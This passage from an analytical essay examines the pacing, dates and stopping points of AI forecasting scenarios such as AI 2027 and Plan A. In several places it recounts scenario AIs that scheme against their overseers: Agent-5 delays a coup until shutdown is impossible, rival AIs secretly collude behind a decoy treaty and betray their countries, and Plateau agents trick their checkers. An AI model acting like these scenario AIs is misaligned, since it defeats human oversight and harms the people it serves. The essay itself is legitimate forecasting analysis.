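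The two explanations are connected in this scenario, because fast research forces governments and companies to decide quickly, and the scenario needs monthly headings to cover those decisions. Human events can also shorten the steps without a takeoff, as they do in the Plateau scenario's hacking wave. Fast research with few human decisions is rarer, and the closest example is June, which has a very short entry.

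### Months finer than the forecast

Under either explanation, the authors still don't know in which month anything will happen. They allow for being off by a factor of five in either direction, so the events of June 2027, five months after January, might happen as early as February 2027 or as late as February 2029. The nine-month takeoff might last less than two months or almost four years. These ranges also assume the starting date is right, although Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030 when the scenario came out.

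The objection seems right if "June 2027" is meant as a forecast accurate to within a few weeks. But the authors say they chose to be as concrete as possible, even though this meant depicting one of many possible futures, because vague claims are hard to argue with and specific ones let people check years later who was right.

In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo describe a practical use for the dates. They recommend writing a detailed trajectory, waiting, and checking whether events are roughly following it. If so, the forecaster estimates how fast reality is moving compared with the story and adjusts the later dates accordingly. This works even if the scenario's dates are wrong, as long as they are specific enough for someone to notice that events are running late, and by how much.

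That is a good defence of the dates in 2025 and 2026, when the scenario predicts things people can look up, like revenue and benchmark scores. It is a weaker defence of the monthly steps in 2027, because if data centers and revenue are growing 25% slower than predicted, that doesn't imply that a research feedback loop that has hardly begun will also be 25% slower.

### What a slower pace does to a month

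Lifland and Kokotajlo first graded the scenario's predictions in February 2026. They found that progress on the quantitative predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. Weighting the categories of prediction equally gives a pace of 58% to 66%, while the 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which they consider less informative than what the AIs can do.

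A forecast's grade can depend heavily on which curve is compared with the data. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' April 2025 model, on which full coding automation came on the scenario's date. It was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the overall estimate to 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75% for his own forecast. The update also dropped older predictions from the comparison, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, one of which had come in far too low. The rise in the estimate therefore doesn't show that AI progress sped up by the same amount between the two gradings.

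A pace factor is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed a scenario depicts. With a pace factor of p, one scenario month takes 1/p real months, so an event that the scenario places T months after its publication in April 2025 happens T/p months after publication. The table applies this to the start of January 2027 and the start of December 2027.

| Pace factor | Length of one scenario month | "January 2027" becomes | "December 2027" becomes |
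|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33 days | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| 0.75 | 40 days | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 0.65 | 46 days | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 0.6 | 50 days | March 2028 | September 2029 |

The simple sum agrees well with the authors' own new dates. At 65%, their takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. Kokotajlo puts full automation of coding in mid-2027 at 75%, and in early 2028 at 60%. His milestone is the automated coder, which is slightly less demanding than the superhuman coder dated March 2027, so it belongs nearer the start of that year.

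Stretching every step by the same pace factor is probably too simple. The AI Futures Project expects training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future. Allowing for this in its newer model moves takeoff from late 2027–mid-2029 to mid-2028–mid-2030. Takeoff then lasts two years, so each month of 2027 in the story would take about two real months, while earlier periods would stretch by less.

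### The lag in research uplift

The pace factor may obscure a larger shortfall in the multiplier, which the scenario's authors also call "AI software R&D uplift". Of everything they graded, the multiplier matters most for how far the steps should shrink. An article in the newsletter Second Thoughts reported that uplift was only 17% of the scenario's prediction for early 2026, and argued that the 65% average mostly reflected less important measures such as benchmark scores and data centers.

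Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that the figure was real but misleading. When they wrote the scenario, they thought AI was already speeding up research more than it was. They later lowered their estimate for early 2025, but the grading still used the original one as its starting point. Suppose, as an invented example, that the scenario has uplift rising from 1.20 to 1.50, and the authors now believe that it really rose from 1.05 to 1.25. Measured from the original starting point, uplift has risen by 0.05 of the predicted 0.30, or 17%. Measured from the corrected one, it has risen by 0.20, or 67%.

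Kokotajlo summarized the line as having about the slope they expected but being lower throughout. Lifland wrote that the pace was "17% slower" than predicted, which would mean 83% of the predicted pace. Since he also called the number low, he presumably meant 17% of the predicted pace, as Kokotajlo did.

So uplift did lag badly, but probably not because it had almost stopped rising. By August 2026 it was still far behind most of the other measures, for the same reason as before. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the biggest miss by then was public salience, meaning how much AI is on people's minds, although the authors suspect that they picked a poor survey to measure it.

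The size of the speedups before full automation still matters, because those speedups help bring full automation about. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the models behind *AI 2027* had, in significant part because it assumed smaller speedups before that point. The project's forecasts have since moved earlier again.

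Their favourite method now starts from coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers' work. Research as a whole speeds up less, because experiments still need compute. The method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses in August 2026 were that coding uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that full automation would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these guesses, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so full automation would arrive in May 2028.

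The weak point is the starting value, which is how much AI coding tools already speed up work. A METR study found a coding uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4, but employees of an AI company may well overestimate how much its product helps them. With Kokotajlo's other two guesses unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 leads to full automation in May 2029, and an uplift of 4 leads to it 20 months earlier, in September 2027.

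The same update also made very short steps look less realistic. In the earlier model, each algorithmic discovery sped up research immediately. The new model includes the time it takes to train an AI that uses the discovery, which made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. If a training run takes several weeks, most four-day steps in September 2027 would include new ideas from researchers but no new AI.

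## Why the steps get longer again after superintelligence

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs are faster in 2028 than at any earlier point. A century passes inside the collective of Agent-5 copies in the first half of that year, but the scenario covers it in one sentence, under a heading that spans twelve months. If steps shrank only because AI research sped up, the shortest steps would be in 2028.

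Several things could explain why the steps get longer again. The pace of events may now depend on factories and robots instead of research. People may have no decisions left that could change the outcome. The authors may be unable to foresee the details, or they may need to finish the story. The slowdown ending and *AI 2040* help distinguish these explanations because people stay in charge for longer in both.

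### AI time and calendar time

In a footnote, AI Futures Project supposes that Agent-5 copies read, write and think 200 times faster than a human, so half a calendar year contains a century of AI time (200 × 0.5 = 100 years). That is long enough for institutions to rise and fall and for new ideologies to spread. In another footnote, the Agent-4 collective goes through about a decade of "history" in two months, which matches the same calculation at 60 times human speed, Agent-4's speed in October 2027.

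AI time measures how long a single copy thinks, not the total work done by all the copies or the progress of their research. OpenBrain has 400,000 copies of Agent-5 in November 2027, and a century of thinking by each would add up to 40 million years. AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Frontiers* summarises September 2027 as 300,000 copies that think about 50 times faster than humans and make a year of algorithmic progress every week. Thinking speed and research speed happen to match in that month, but in March the AIs think 30 times faster than humans and speed up research only fourfold.

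| Step | AI thinking speed (human = 1) | Length of step | AI time in the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 30 | 1 month | 2.5 years |
| September 2027 | 50 | 1 month | 4 years |
| October 2027, race ending | 60 | 1 month | 5 years |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | 75 | 1 month | 6 years |
| April 2028, slowdown ending | 40 | 1 month | 3 years |
| 2028, race ending | 200 | 12 months | 200 years |

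The last row assumes that Agent-5 keeps up its average speed all year. AI 2027 would have needed 48 headings for 2028, or about one a week, to give each step as much AI time as September 2027. All the dates in the 2028 entry are human ones, though the scenario could have counted AI time instead, with a heading like "Year 40 of the Agent-5 collective" in the middle of March. The entry opens in "mid-2028", Agent-5 promises the army new weapons within a few months, and the robot count is for the end of the year.

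So the steps follow the calendar. That still leaves the switch unexplained, because the authors could have followed the calendar in months.

### A robot economy that doubles in a year

After December 2027, the most important events in the race ending happen in factories. America and China set up special economic zones where AIs plan everything and use phones and augmented-reality glasses to tell human workers how to build each part of a factory. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and by the end of 2028 the zones make a million robots a month. An AI can design a robot very quickly, but someone still has to buy, ship and assemble the equipment.

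The authors think the zones would double in size in about a year if they had to supply themselves. They would grow faster in practice, because they can buy materials and machinery from the ordinary economy, which takes about twenty years to double. According to a box in *AI 2027*, economic growth in the story accelerates by about 1.5 orders of magnitude over a few years. That gives a doubling time of

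20 years / 10^1.5 ≈ 0.63 years, or between seven and eight months

A yearly step therefore contains between 1 and 1.6 doublings of the robot economy. The four-month steps of 2025 and 2026 contained about 1.3 doublings of METR's time horizon, at the rate it has grown since 2024. If each heading is meant to cover roughly one doubling of whatever is driving the story, yearly steps suit the robot economy about as well as four-month steps suited AI models. There is no sign that the authors worked this out, but the comparison makes the yearly headings look less strange.

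The doubling time is a guess, based partly on the fact that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. The authors estimate that Tesla's Shanghai plant produces 1.5 million tons of cars a year and that the building weighs well under a million tons. They base the building's weight on the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has about 60% of the plant's floor area. At equal weight per square foot, the plant would weigh about 590,000 tons and produce that weight in under five months. But the plant produces cars rather than copies of itself, and it depends on steel mills, chip factories and battery makers, which a robot economy would also have to copy. The authors acknowledge that this is hard to predict, and compare it to asking the inventors of the steam engine about modern car factories.

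Growth could also be much faster. Insects can double their numbers in weeks, and the source describes hypothetical artificial algae that double twice a day and cover the oceans in two months. Factories would no longer be slow in such a world, and a writer who wanted one doubling per heading would need two headings a day. The yearly steps fit only because the story ends before growth gets close to that rate.

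The pace also depends on what the AI wants. In December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly stage a coup, but humans could probably still shut it down, so it waits. According to a footnote, it cares much more about reliability than speed. Starting to settle space a few years late would lose it only a tiny fraction of the universe it could ever reach, so even a small improvement in its odds justifies waiting. Consensus-1, the joint successor to the American and Chinese AIs, later holds off its betrayal for "unusually long (by human standards)". A more impatient AI might have completed the takeover in a few weeks of 2028, and a yearly heading would then have been too coarse.

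Factories can't be the whole explanation, because the slowdown ending has the same kind of factories and keeps its monthly headings. Its robot build-up starts in February 2028 and is projected to reach a million robots a month by the middle of the year, sooner than in the race ending. Both endings also have a section called "The AI Economy", which describes in almost the same words how people are losing their jobs but the AIs manage the change so well that nobody minds. That section covers all of 2028 in the race ending and only October in the slowdown ending.

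### Where people still have decisions to make

The slowdown ending has 23 monthly headings in a row, compared with 12 in the race ending. The table starts just after the endings split.

| Period | What happens | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Isolated copies of Agent-4 contradict each other about their research | To shut Agent-4 down and build Safer-1, which reasons in English |
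| November 2027 | OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50% | To close five rival projects and let a joint committee approve the AIs' goals |
| December 2027 | China wants both sides to slow down | To do nothing, because neither side trusts the other |
| January 2028 | OpenBrain builds Safer-2, which has the intended goals | In Beijing, to bet on a quick alignment method |
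| February 2028 | Safer-3 beats top experts at nearly every cognitive task | To try to beat China instead of making a deal |
| March 2028 | Presidential primaries | To give both parties equal access to Safer-3 |
| April 2028 | Superintelligence arrives with Safer-4 | To carry on, although some researchers beg for more time |
| May 2028 | The President announces superhuman AI | To release a smaller version to the public |
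| June 2028 | American-Chinese summit | In Beijing, to keep the Americans away from China's AI |
| July 2028 | The two countries' AIs strike a secret bargain | To accept the treaty that the AIs offer as cover |
| August 2028 | Both sides start replacing their chips | Nothing new |
| September 2028 | Candidates argue over who controls the AIs | To keep the election mostly fair |
| October 2028 | Robots and new medicines spread | Nothing new |
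| November 2028 | Presidential election | To elect the Vice President |
| 2029 | Fusion power, cures, a basic income | How to live without work |
| 2030 | A coup in China, a world government, rockets | Very little that the AIs haven't planned for |

By this rough count, people make a significant new decision in 12 of the 14 monthly entries. The two without one, August and October, are short, at about 75 and 115 words. But the election entry is even shorter, so entries with a decision aren't always long.

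The race ending fits this pattern well. Humans still have a real choice in November 2027, when China offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty and the President turns them down. The December entry ends by saying that November was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future, and the next heading is "2028". In the slowdown ending, the monthly headings stop after the election, and AI 2027 later says that the core power struggle on the committee would most likely have played out in 2028. In both endings, the steps get longer just after the authors think the outcome is mostly settled.

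People still have decisions to make after November 2028. A footnote to the slowdown ending lists questions that somebody still has to answer, such as who owns the resources in space, what rights digital minds should have, and whether people may copy their own brains. These are larger questions than who wins an election. The story also leaves open whether the committee will give up its power. But none of these decisions has a deadline, and the story doesn't depend on their order. The events of 2028 do have to come in order, because the summit fails before the AIs bargain, and the treaty then lifts the Vice President in the polls before the vote.

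The election also has a fixed date, so once the authors had written about the primaries in March, monthly headings were a natural way to count down to November. A scenario in which superintelligence arrived in April 2029, a year with no presidential election, might have switched to yearly steps much sooner.

### How much the authors can foresee

In its October 2027 entry, just before the endings split, AI 2027 warns that it is now guessing at the strategy of AIs more capable than the best humans in most domains, and compares this to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. This difficulty does not seem to explain the longer steps, because the slowdown ending has seven more monthly headings after its superintelligence arrives.

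One of those seven months, July 2028, contains a very detailed account of superintelligent strategy. China's AI secretly admits to Safer-4 that it doesn't care about China and offers to betray the country. The two AIs divide up the resources of space according to their relative power, draft a decoy treaty for the humans, and design a new AI and new chips to enforce the real treaty. Surely no one could foresee any of this with confidence. The scenario includes it anyway because, according to the October box, much of the project's value would be lost if the story ended with an abstract claim that the AI finds a way to win.

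Long steps could still be a way of claiming less, since "2029" is a safer date for a treaty than "May 2029". But the race ending still puts new economic zones in late 2029, about three months of expansion around human settlements in early 2030, and the killing in mid-2030. Those dates are nearly as precise as the four-month headings of 2025.

Limited foresight better explains what is left out within a step. A century of Agent-5's history gets a sentence and a footnote, which lists only things that could happen in any century. It would be very hard to predict what a superhuman society argues about in its sixtieth year. But the story is about what happens to humans, who see only the results of that century, so an author who knew its details might still have left them out.

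### The need for an ending

Both endings of *AI 2027* close with rockets and the settlement of space, and both get there quickly once it's clear who will control the future. The November 2028 entry ends with the world changing dramatically "over the next few years", which reads like the start of an epilogue. *AI 2027* doesn't predict that change slows down at that point, and in a footnote it predicts that the world of the slowdown ending will transform "much more dramatically" by 2035 or so.

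According to the print edition of *AI 2027*, the authors started over many times before they had a story they found plausible. By the last draft they would have known which event settled the plot, and could cover everything after it in longer steps. But this explanation fits almost any scenario, since long steps near the end would support it whether or not superintelligence had arrived.

*AI 2040* offers better evidence, because Scott Alexander has commented on one of its dates. As he describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), America and China agree in the late 2020s to monitor each other's AI chips. From the early 2030s, they raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, and in the mid-2030s they pause at AIs about as capable as the top human geniuses. Those AIs work on making their successors trustworthy. Around 2040, once everyone is very sure that this has worked, governments give the AIs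 final say over things like nuclear weapons, while people keep control of ordinary policy. An intelligence explosion soon follows.

Alexander says that superintelligence arrives promptly "just for narrative flow". Before the handover, delay is dangerous because the treaty could collapse, and because China might have hidden about 1.5% of its chips and could use them to build a dangerous AI in somewhat over a decade. After the handover, trustworthy AIs guard against these risks, so there is little reason to hurry. If the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure, he thinks people should wait.

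A story with that long a wait would need either one very long jump or sixty more yearly headings, most of them for years in which the AIs were still checking. So the needs of the story did affect a date. But Alexander was explaining when an event happens, not how long a step is. He also wrote less of *AI 2040* than of *AI 2027*, and he says that the post gives only his own opinions.

He also gives the intended audience as a reason for what happens to the text after superintelligence. The authors moved the division of the galaxies into an epilogue and a supplement because they worried that Washington policymakers would find the auction rules too weird. They still wrote it, and one of them explained in a comment that the AIs could probably solve nearly all the remaining problems themselves, but that AI Futures Project wanted to sketch possible solutions instead of stopping at the handover.

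### Yearly steps before superintelligence

*AI 2040* also has yearly steps long before its explosion, so yearly steps don't require superintelligence. The economy is already growing very fast in those years. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, write of "economic growth roughly doubling every year", which presumably means that the economy doubles, not its growth rate. Alexander reports that every person's yearly dividend, which rises with the production of compute, goes from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, a 64-fold increase, or six doublings.

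A yearly heading can therefore cover one doubling of the economy or three doublings of the dividend. This weakens the idea that authors choose steps to match a doubling time, although yearly steps still coincide with factory growth in both *AI 2040* and the race ending.

*AI 2040* also includes many human decisions, as governments negotiate the treaty, inspect each other's data centers, and agree on when to raise the ceiling. Yet it doesn't have monthly headings throughout. Together, the AI Futures Project's scenarios suggest that monthly steps need human decisions and fast AI research at the same time.

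| | AI research runs fast | Governments hold AI research back |
|---|---|---|
| People can still change the outcome | Months: 2027, and the slowdown ending until November 2028 | Years: most of *AI 2040* |
| The outcome is mostly settled | Years: the race ending from 2028, the slowdown ending from 2029 | No example |

The long steps in *AI 2040* make sense because a treaty that slows research lets people take years over decisions they would otherwise have to make within months. But the scenario's length would have ruled out monthly steps anyway. It covers 14 years, or 168 months. If each month got about 550 words, the average for a month of 2027 in *AI 2027*, the scenario would run to about 92,000 words, as long as a novel. The treatment of the late 2020s also suggests that length mattered. Those years get only one heading each, even though superintelligence is due in 2030 unless somebody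 acts, and the two governments have to reach their treaty before then.

The race ending alone can't show why the steps get longer, because superintelligence arrives, people lose control, and robots become central to the plot within a few weeks of each other. The slowdown ending spreads these events out. Robots start to matter in February 2028, superintelligence arrives in April, and the election comes in November. The steps get longer only after the election, which is evidence that factories and limited foresight aren't enough to explain the change.

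The steps may get longer because humans have no important decisions left to make, or because the story has to wrap up. We can't tell which from this scenario, because both endings are about who will control the future, and the plot is over once that is decided. To tell, we would need a scenario in which people lose control early but the monthly headings continue, perhaps because the author is interested in how the factories get built.

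## Where authors stop, and the reasons they give

The main scenarios differ a lot in their last dates and in how much they cover after superintelligence arrives. A scenario about who will control the future can end once that is decided, but Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario ended before then.

| Scenario | Last date | Story time after superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 looks like* | End of 2026 | None, because the story stops before it |
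| Centre for Future Generations, Plateau | Early 2029 (ending A), mid-2029 (ending B) | None, because it never arrives |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | End of 2030, plus a last paragraph that runs to 2035 | About 3 years, or over 7 with the last paragraph |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | End of 2030 | 2 years and 8 months |
| Plan A, main text | 2040 | Less than a year |

### Why the 2021 story stopped at 2026

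Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like* on 6 August 2021 and presented the stop as a pause for feedback.

The post quotes Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, asking for a story that gives world GDP in every year up to an "insane intelligence explosion". Shlegeris said he couldn't write even one consistent, plausible version, except one with a ridiculously fast takeoff. The five published years do little to meet that request. In the story, any effect of AI on GDP is too small to detect in 2024, and AI assistants still haven't sped up world growth in 2026, so the story ends before the years in which GDP would have been hard to write about.

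Difficulty foreseeing the details doesn't by itself explain why Kokotajlo stopped where he did, because he also struggled with the details of the years he published. He wrote that the work made it "painfully obvious" how little he knew about the future, and that he often kept a development that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of a better one and had to move on.

He gave a fuller explanation in a comment below *What 2026 looks like*, probably written around December 2022, since it mentions how people had received ChatGPT. By the end of 2026 in the story, AIs seemed about to seize power from humans, and he had an unfinished draft of 2027 in which they did. He found AI takeover "difficult and confusing" to write about, wanted to publish the rest of the story first, and never got around to finishing the draft.

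So he had a forecast for the missing years, at least in outline. The draft put the takeover in 2027 and had takeoff begin, though he hadn't written much about takeoff. He expected the story to reach the singularity in about 2028 or 2029. He described the trends and models he relied on as a skeleton and the story as the flesh on it. For 2027, he had the trends and models but had written little of the story.

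That is different from believing that nobody can forecast past a certain point. The two are hard to separate completely, though, because anyone who writes a takeover scene has to forecast how the AIs would do it. Kokotajlo doesn't say whether he was confused about what would happen or about how to tell it.

The last published paragraph is about whether the chatbots of 2026 believe what they say about their own feelings, are fooling themselves, or are knowingly deceiving people. Many people in the story claim to know, but nobody can convince the others. The next paragraph would probably have been hard to write, because a story in which AIs take over the following year would have to answer that question, or at least show what the AIs wanted.

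Even the short summary in his comment needed a lot of defending. Kokotajlo had mentioned Dyson swarms (vast clouds of solar collectors around the sun) as a sign of the singularity. One reader gave a 99.9999% chance that nobody would build one within eight years. The discussion turned to *Eternity in Six Hours*, a paper on dismantling Mercury for raw material, and to whether its plan violated the second law of thermodynamics. One of the paper's authors replied that it didn't. Kokotajlo came to think the more serious problem was that the machinery on Mercury might melt, and asked for help from someone who knew more physics and engineering. A few words about the ending had led to all this, and a full account of 2028 would have contained dozens of such claims.

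### "Chickened out"

In April 2025, when Kokotajlo announced *AI 2027*, he gave a shorter and less flattering explanation. He had intended to write predictions "all the way to AGI and beyond", but "chickened out" and published only up to 2026. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

He doesn't say what scared him. He may have dreaded the work, which would fit the earlier comment. He may also have worried about looking foolish, since a takeover in 2027 would have sounded much stranger in 2021 than better chatbots did. By the time of the comment, though, he said he wanted the ending on the record, because readers who expected advanced AI to be more than twenty years away had found his story roughly right without noticing where it was going. He also challenged them to name any ability needed for a takeover, or for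 speeding up AI research, that the AIs in the story didn't already have in some weak but fast-improving form.

The two explanations probably describe the same reluctance. The earlier one is better evidence because he gave it closer to the event and said what he found hard. "Chickened out" is a self-deprecating joke in the opening lines of an announcement made more than three and a half years after he stopped.

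Insiders' reactions to the post are some evidence that Kokotajlo didn't stop for fear of ridicule, at least from people he knew. When a commenter named Thane (2025) asked how speculative the post had felt when he wrote it, Kokotajlo recalled that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI had told him it seemed about right. But they were reacting to the part that stopped at 2026, and he could hardly count on the same reaction to a chapter in which AIs take over.

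### Why the sequel took until 2025

Alexander gives a separate reason in Astral Codex Ten for why the sequel took so long. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo for its policy team about a year after the post, and while he worked there he was limited in how far he could speculate in public. He left in mid-2024, in what Alexander calls a dramatic split, and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel he had promised.

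His job at OpenAI can't explain why the 2021 post stopped where it did, or the first year of delay, because he hadn't started there yet. Of the 44 months between the post and *AI 2027*, roughly 12 passed before he joined OpenAI, he worked there for 22 to 24, and he spent 9 or 10 on the new project. The job therefore accounts for at most a little over half the gap.

It's also unclear how much the limits mattered. In his comment about the unfinished draft, he mentions nonpublic things he had seen at OpenAI, so he must have written it after joining. He was evidently able to say in public that his story led to an AI takeover in 2027, but a company might allow a paragraph saying that and still object to a whole published scenario.

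After he left, he had more freedom and more help. His new colleagues included Lifland, who has an excellent forecasting record, and Romeo Dean, who was becoming an expert in AI hardware. Alexander joined part-time in October 2024 to help with writing and publicity. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project calls the 2021 story a "lower-effort" exercise. Writing scenarios has since become a large part of its work, and in a 2026 post it said it was mostly focused on research and writing for its next big scenario, presumably Plan A.

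Kokotajlo left OpenAI at about the same time as he gained a team and started working on the scenario full-time, so we can't tell whether he would have finished the story with only OpenAI's permission. He was free to finish it in the year before he joined the company but didn't, which suggests that freedom alone wasn't enough.

### Why *AI 2027* went on

The sequel could also have stopped in October 2027, or that December, when superintelligence arrives in the race ending. It continues because, according to its October box, an abstract claim that the AI wins would have lost much of the project's value.

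According to *AI 2027*, very few people had tried to describe a plausible path through the development of superintelligence, and the team wrote the scenario to fill that gap. This purpose also gave them a reason to continue the story past the arrival of superintelligence, since stopping there would have left out part of the path.

Stopping in December 2027 would also have left out what happens to people. In Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten, a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with ours) starts killing humans as early as 2030, more than two years after that date, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo, describes the scenario as a path to "AGI by 2027 and AI takeover by 2030", and only the longer version includes both.

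Going on has a cost for a team that says in *AI 2027* that its goal is predictive accuracy, because extra periods make the whole story less likely. Suppose the authors gave a 10% chance to everything up to December 2027 and a 50% chance to each of the next three years, given the years before it. (These numbers are invented, and very generous.) The full story would then have a probability of

0.10 × 0.5³ = 0.0125, or 1.25%

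Stopping three years earlier would have made the story eight times as likely to come true. If accuracy had been the only goal, the story should have ended as early as possible.

The *AI 2027* team knew that the later part of the scenario was weaker. In his reply to Thane, Kokotajlo said that *AI 2027* felt more speculative to him than his 2021 story. The 2021 story mostly followed ordinary growth in AI abilities and its effects on society, while *AI 2027* does that for about two years and then "things go wild". He said it would be a huge achievement if *AI 2027* looked as accurate in 2029 as the 2021 story did in 2025.

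He made a similar comparison when Collier interviewed him, but counted technological changes instead of years. The 2021 story goes from AIs that predict text to AIs that generate it, then to AIs that reason in notes to themselves, and finally to agents. *AI 2027* covers fewer years before its most dramatic events but more changes, including large organisations of agents, models that keep learning while in use, entirely new designs, and an intelligence explosion. By this measure, the 2021 story stopped just before the changes he later found harder to predict, though he wrote about them in 2025 when they were still hard to predict.

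Kokotajlo told Thane that the authors deleted many subplots and "cute and cool ideas", partly because space was limited and partly because several authors and reviewers were involved. They still kept the ending, and the race version covers the period from superintelligence to the settlement of space in a seventh of its text.

The forum version of *AI 2027* contains only the first half of the story. Kokotajlo stopped there because he wanted people to read it on the project's website, where a dashboard updates as they scroll, and not because of any limit on what he could foresee.

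A forecast can also leave out the ending that a scenario has to supply. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* describes a later update by Kokotajlo and his co-authors. That update, since superseded, put superintelligence in 2034 but gave no date by which AI might destroy humanity. The headline still reports a delay to the destruction, although the only date for it was mid-2030, in one of the scenario's two endings.

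### What Plan A moved to an epilogue

Plan A also continues until superintelligence exists, but its main text stops much sooner afterwards. In the next part of the story, the superintelligent AIs solve whatever philosophical problems they can, predict whatever they can, and help human governments plan a future in space. Plan A then proposes auctioning galaxies to decide who owns them.

According to *Introducing Plan A*, the team moved this part to an epilogue and a supplement to avoid putting off Washington policymakers. Someone who might support monitoring AI chips could stop taking the plan seriously on reaching the auction rules. The main text now leaves those rules out, and readers interested in the galaxies can still read about them in the epilogue and supplement.

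Alexander's other remarks about the drafting fit this account. He called the middle course between fast and slow AI progress the "Golden Path" until more dignified team members removed the phrase. He calls the payments a "citizen's dividend" because someone warned him not to write "UBI" (universal basic income). He stayed off the author list partly so he could discuss the plan his own way with less bad publicity for the team. Even in his own post, he leaves out some dangerous technologies because he expects readers to call them implausible.

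Axios, which got the first look at Plan A, reports that one policymaker, Vice President JD Vance, had read *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's readers in 2021 were a workshop, a forum, and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk, where he hoped to use a collection of such stories in strategy discussions. Those readers could probably have handled a scenario that included an auction of galaxies.

The authors had already written the space material, so they can't have cut it from the main text to save effort or because they had nothing to say about the period. Concern about policymakers may not have been their only reason, though. By the handover to the AIs in about 2040, the question of whether humanity survives is mostly settled and the plan for governments has served its purpose, so a writer who wasn't worried about policymakers might still have put the space material in an epilogue.

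Plan A's aim also explains why its main text doesn't stop earlier. Kokotajlo told Alexander that the plan is meant as a minimum standard for other proposals, so when a politician proposes a ban on data centers or a retraining program, people should ask whether the politician has a vision of where everything ends up, and whether it is at least as good as Plan A's. If Plan A stopped during the pause of the mid-2030s, it wouldn't offer such a vision.

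### A scenario without superintelligence

The Plateau scenario needs a different kind of ending because its AI never takes off. In the summary by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a shortage of data limits progress by 2026, and AI agents learn to trick the software that checks their work instead of mastering their tasks. By 2027, attention has moved to smaller, cheaper models that run locally. The story then splits into two endings, A Bright Winter and Decentralised Mayhem.

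CFG's summary presents the first of these as a question about 2029: what if slower, decentralised AI brings resilience, trust and wider access? That suggests the story can stop once the two versions of the world are different enough for policymakers to compare. The summary gives no reason why this takes until 2029 rather than 2028 or 2035, so this reading is a guess based on the scenarios' purpose.

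### Sorting the reasons

The table separates reasons that someone involved has stated from reasons that seem likely from the text. Some stopping points appear more than once because they probably had several reasons.

| Kind of reason | Where it applies | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Effort and difficulty | The 2021 stop, and the unfinished draft | Stated by Kokotajlo |
| Lack of nerve | The 2021 stop | Stated by Kokotajlo, who doesn't say what he feared |
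| Employer | The missing sequel, from about 2022 to mid-2024 | Stated by Alexander |
| Audience | Space material moved out of Plan A's main text | Stated by Alexander |
| Purpose served | The last dates of *AI 2027*, Plan A's main text and Plateau | Inferred from what each scenario is for |
| Outcome already settled | The last dates of *AI 2027* and Plan A's main text | Inferred from the plots |
| Detail no longer forecastable | Possibly the 2021 stop | Inferred, and weakly supported |

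The stated reasons all explain something that looks missing. Kokotajlo had promised more years, and Plan A has a section that was written but isn't in the main text, so people wanted an explanation. Hardly anyone asks why *AI 2027* doesn't continue to 2060. Authors whose stories simply end don't have to explain why, so the stated reasons probably make effort, employers and audiences look more important as reasons for stopping than they are across scenarios in general.

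"Outcome already settled" is a weaker explanation than the plots suggest. In the race ending, humans lose their last plausible chance of control in November 2027, but the story continues for more than two and a half years before the AI kills them. If a settled outcome were enough to make an author stop, the story would have ended in 2027. The authors seem to have wanted to show the consequences too, so their purpose is probably a better explanation. The 2021 story fits even less well, because it stops just before the event that would have settled the outcome.

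We can use a scenario's purpose to explain almost any last date once we know the date, so those entries need some caution too. The best-supported one is *AI 2027*, because its authors said what they wanted to provide and why an earlier, vaguer ending wouldn't have provided it. That explains why they continued past superintelligence, but not why they stopped in 2030 when they could have taken the story further into space.

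The explanation with the least support is that authors stop because they can't forecast the details. Kokotajlo's "difficult and confusing" could partly mean that he couldn't foresee how a takeover would go, but he already had a year in mind for it and a draft in which it happened. Four years later, with a team and more time, he wrote about a takeover and the superintelligence behind it, while openly calling the result more speculative. His decision to write those pages doesn't show whether he should have trusted them.

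## Whether superintelligence puts an end to detailed forecasting

Kokotajlo eventually wrote the takeover he had left out in 2021, and *AI 2027* follows its superintelligences for years after they arrive. According to an old argument, nobody can forecast this period reliably, because people can't foresee what a much smarter mind will do. If the argument is correct, the 2021 story stopped in about the right place, and the last part of *AI 2027* is fiction, even though it gives dates.

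### The opaque wall

The argument goes back to a rejection letter from the editor John Campbell to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. Vinge had published a story about a chimpanzee with an artificially enhanced mind. When he tried to write something like the obvious sequel, about the first enhanced human, Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an encyclopedia entry on predicting minds smarter than one's own, opens with Vinge's account of the letter.

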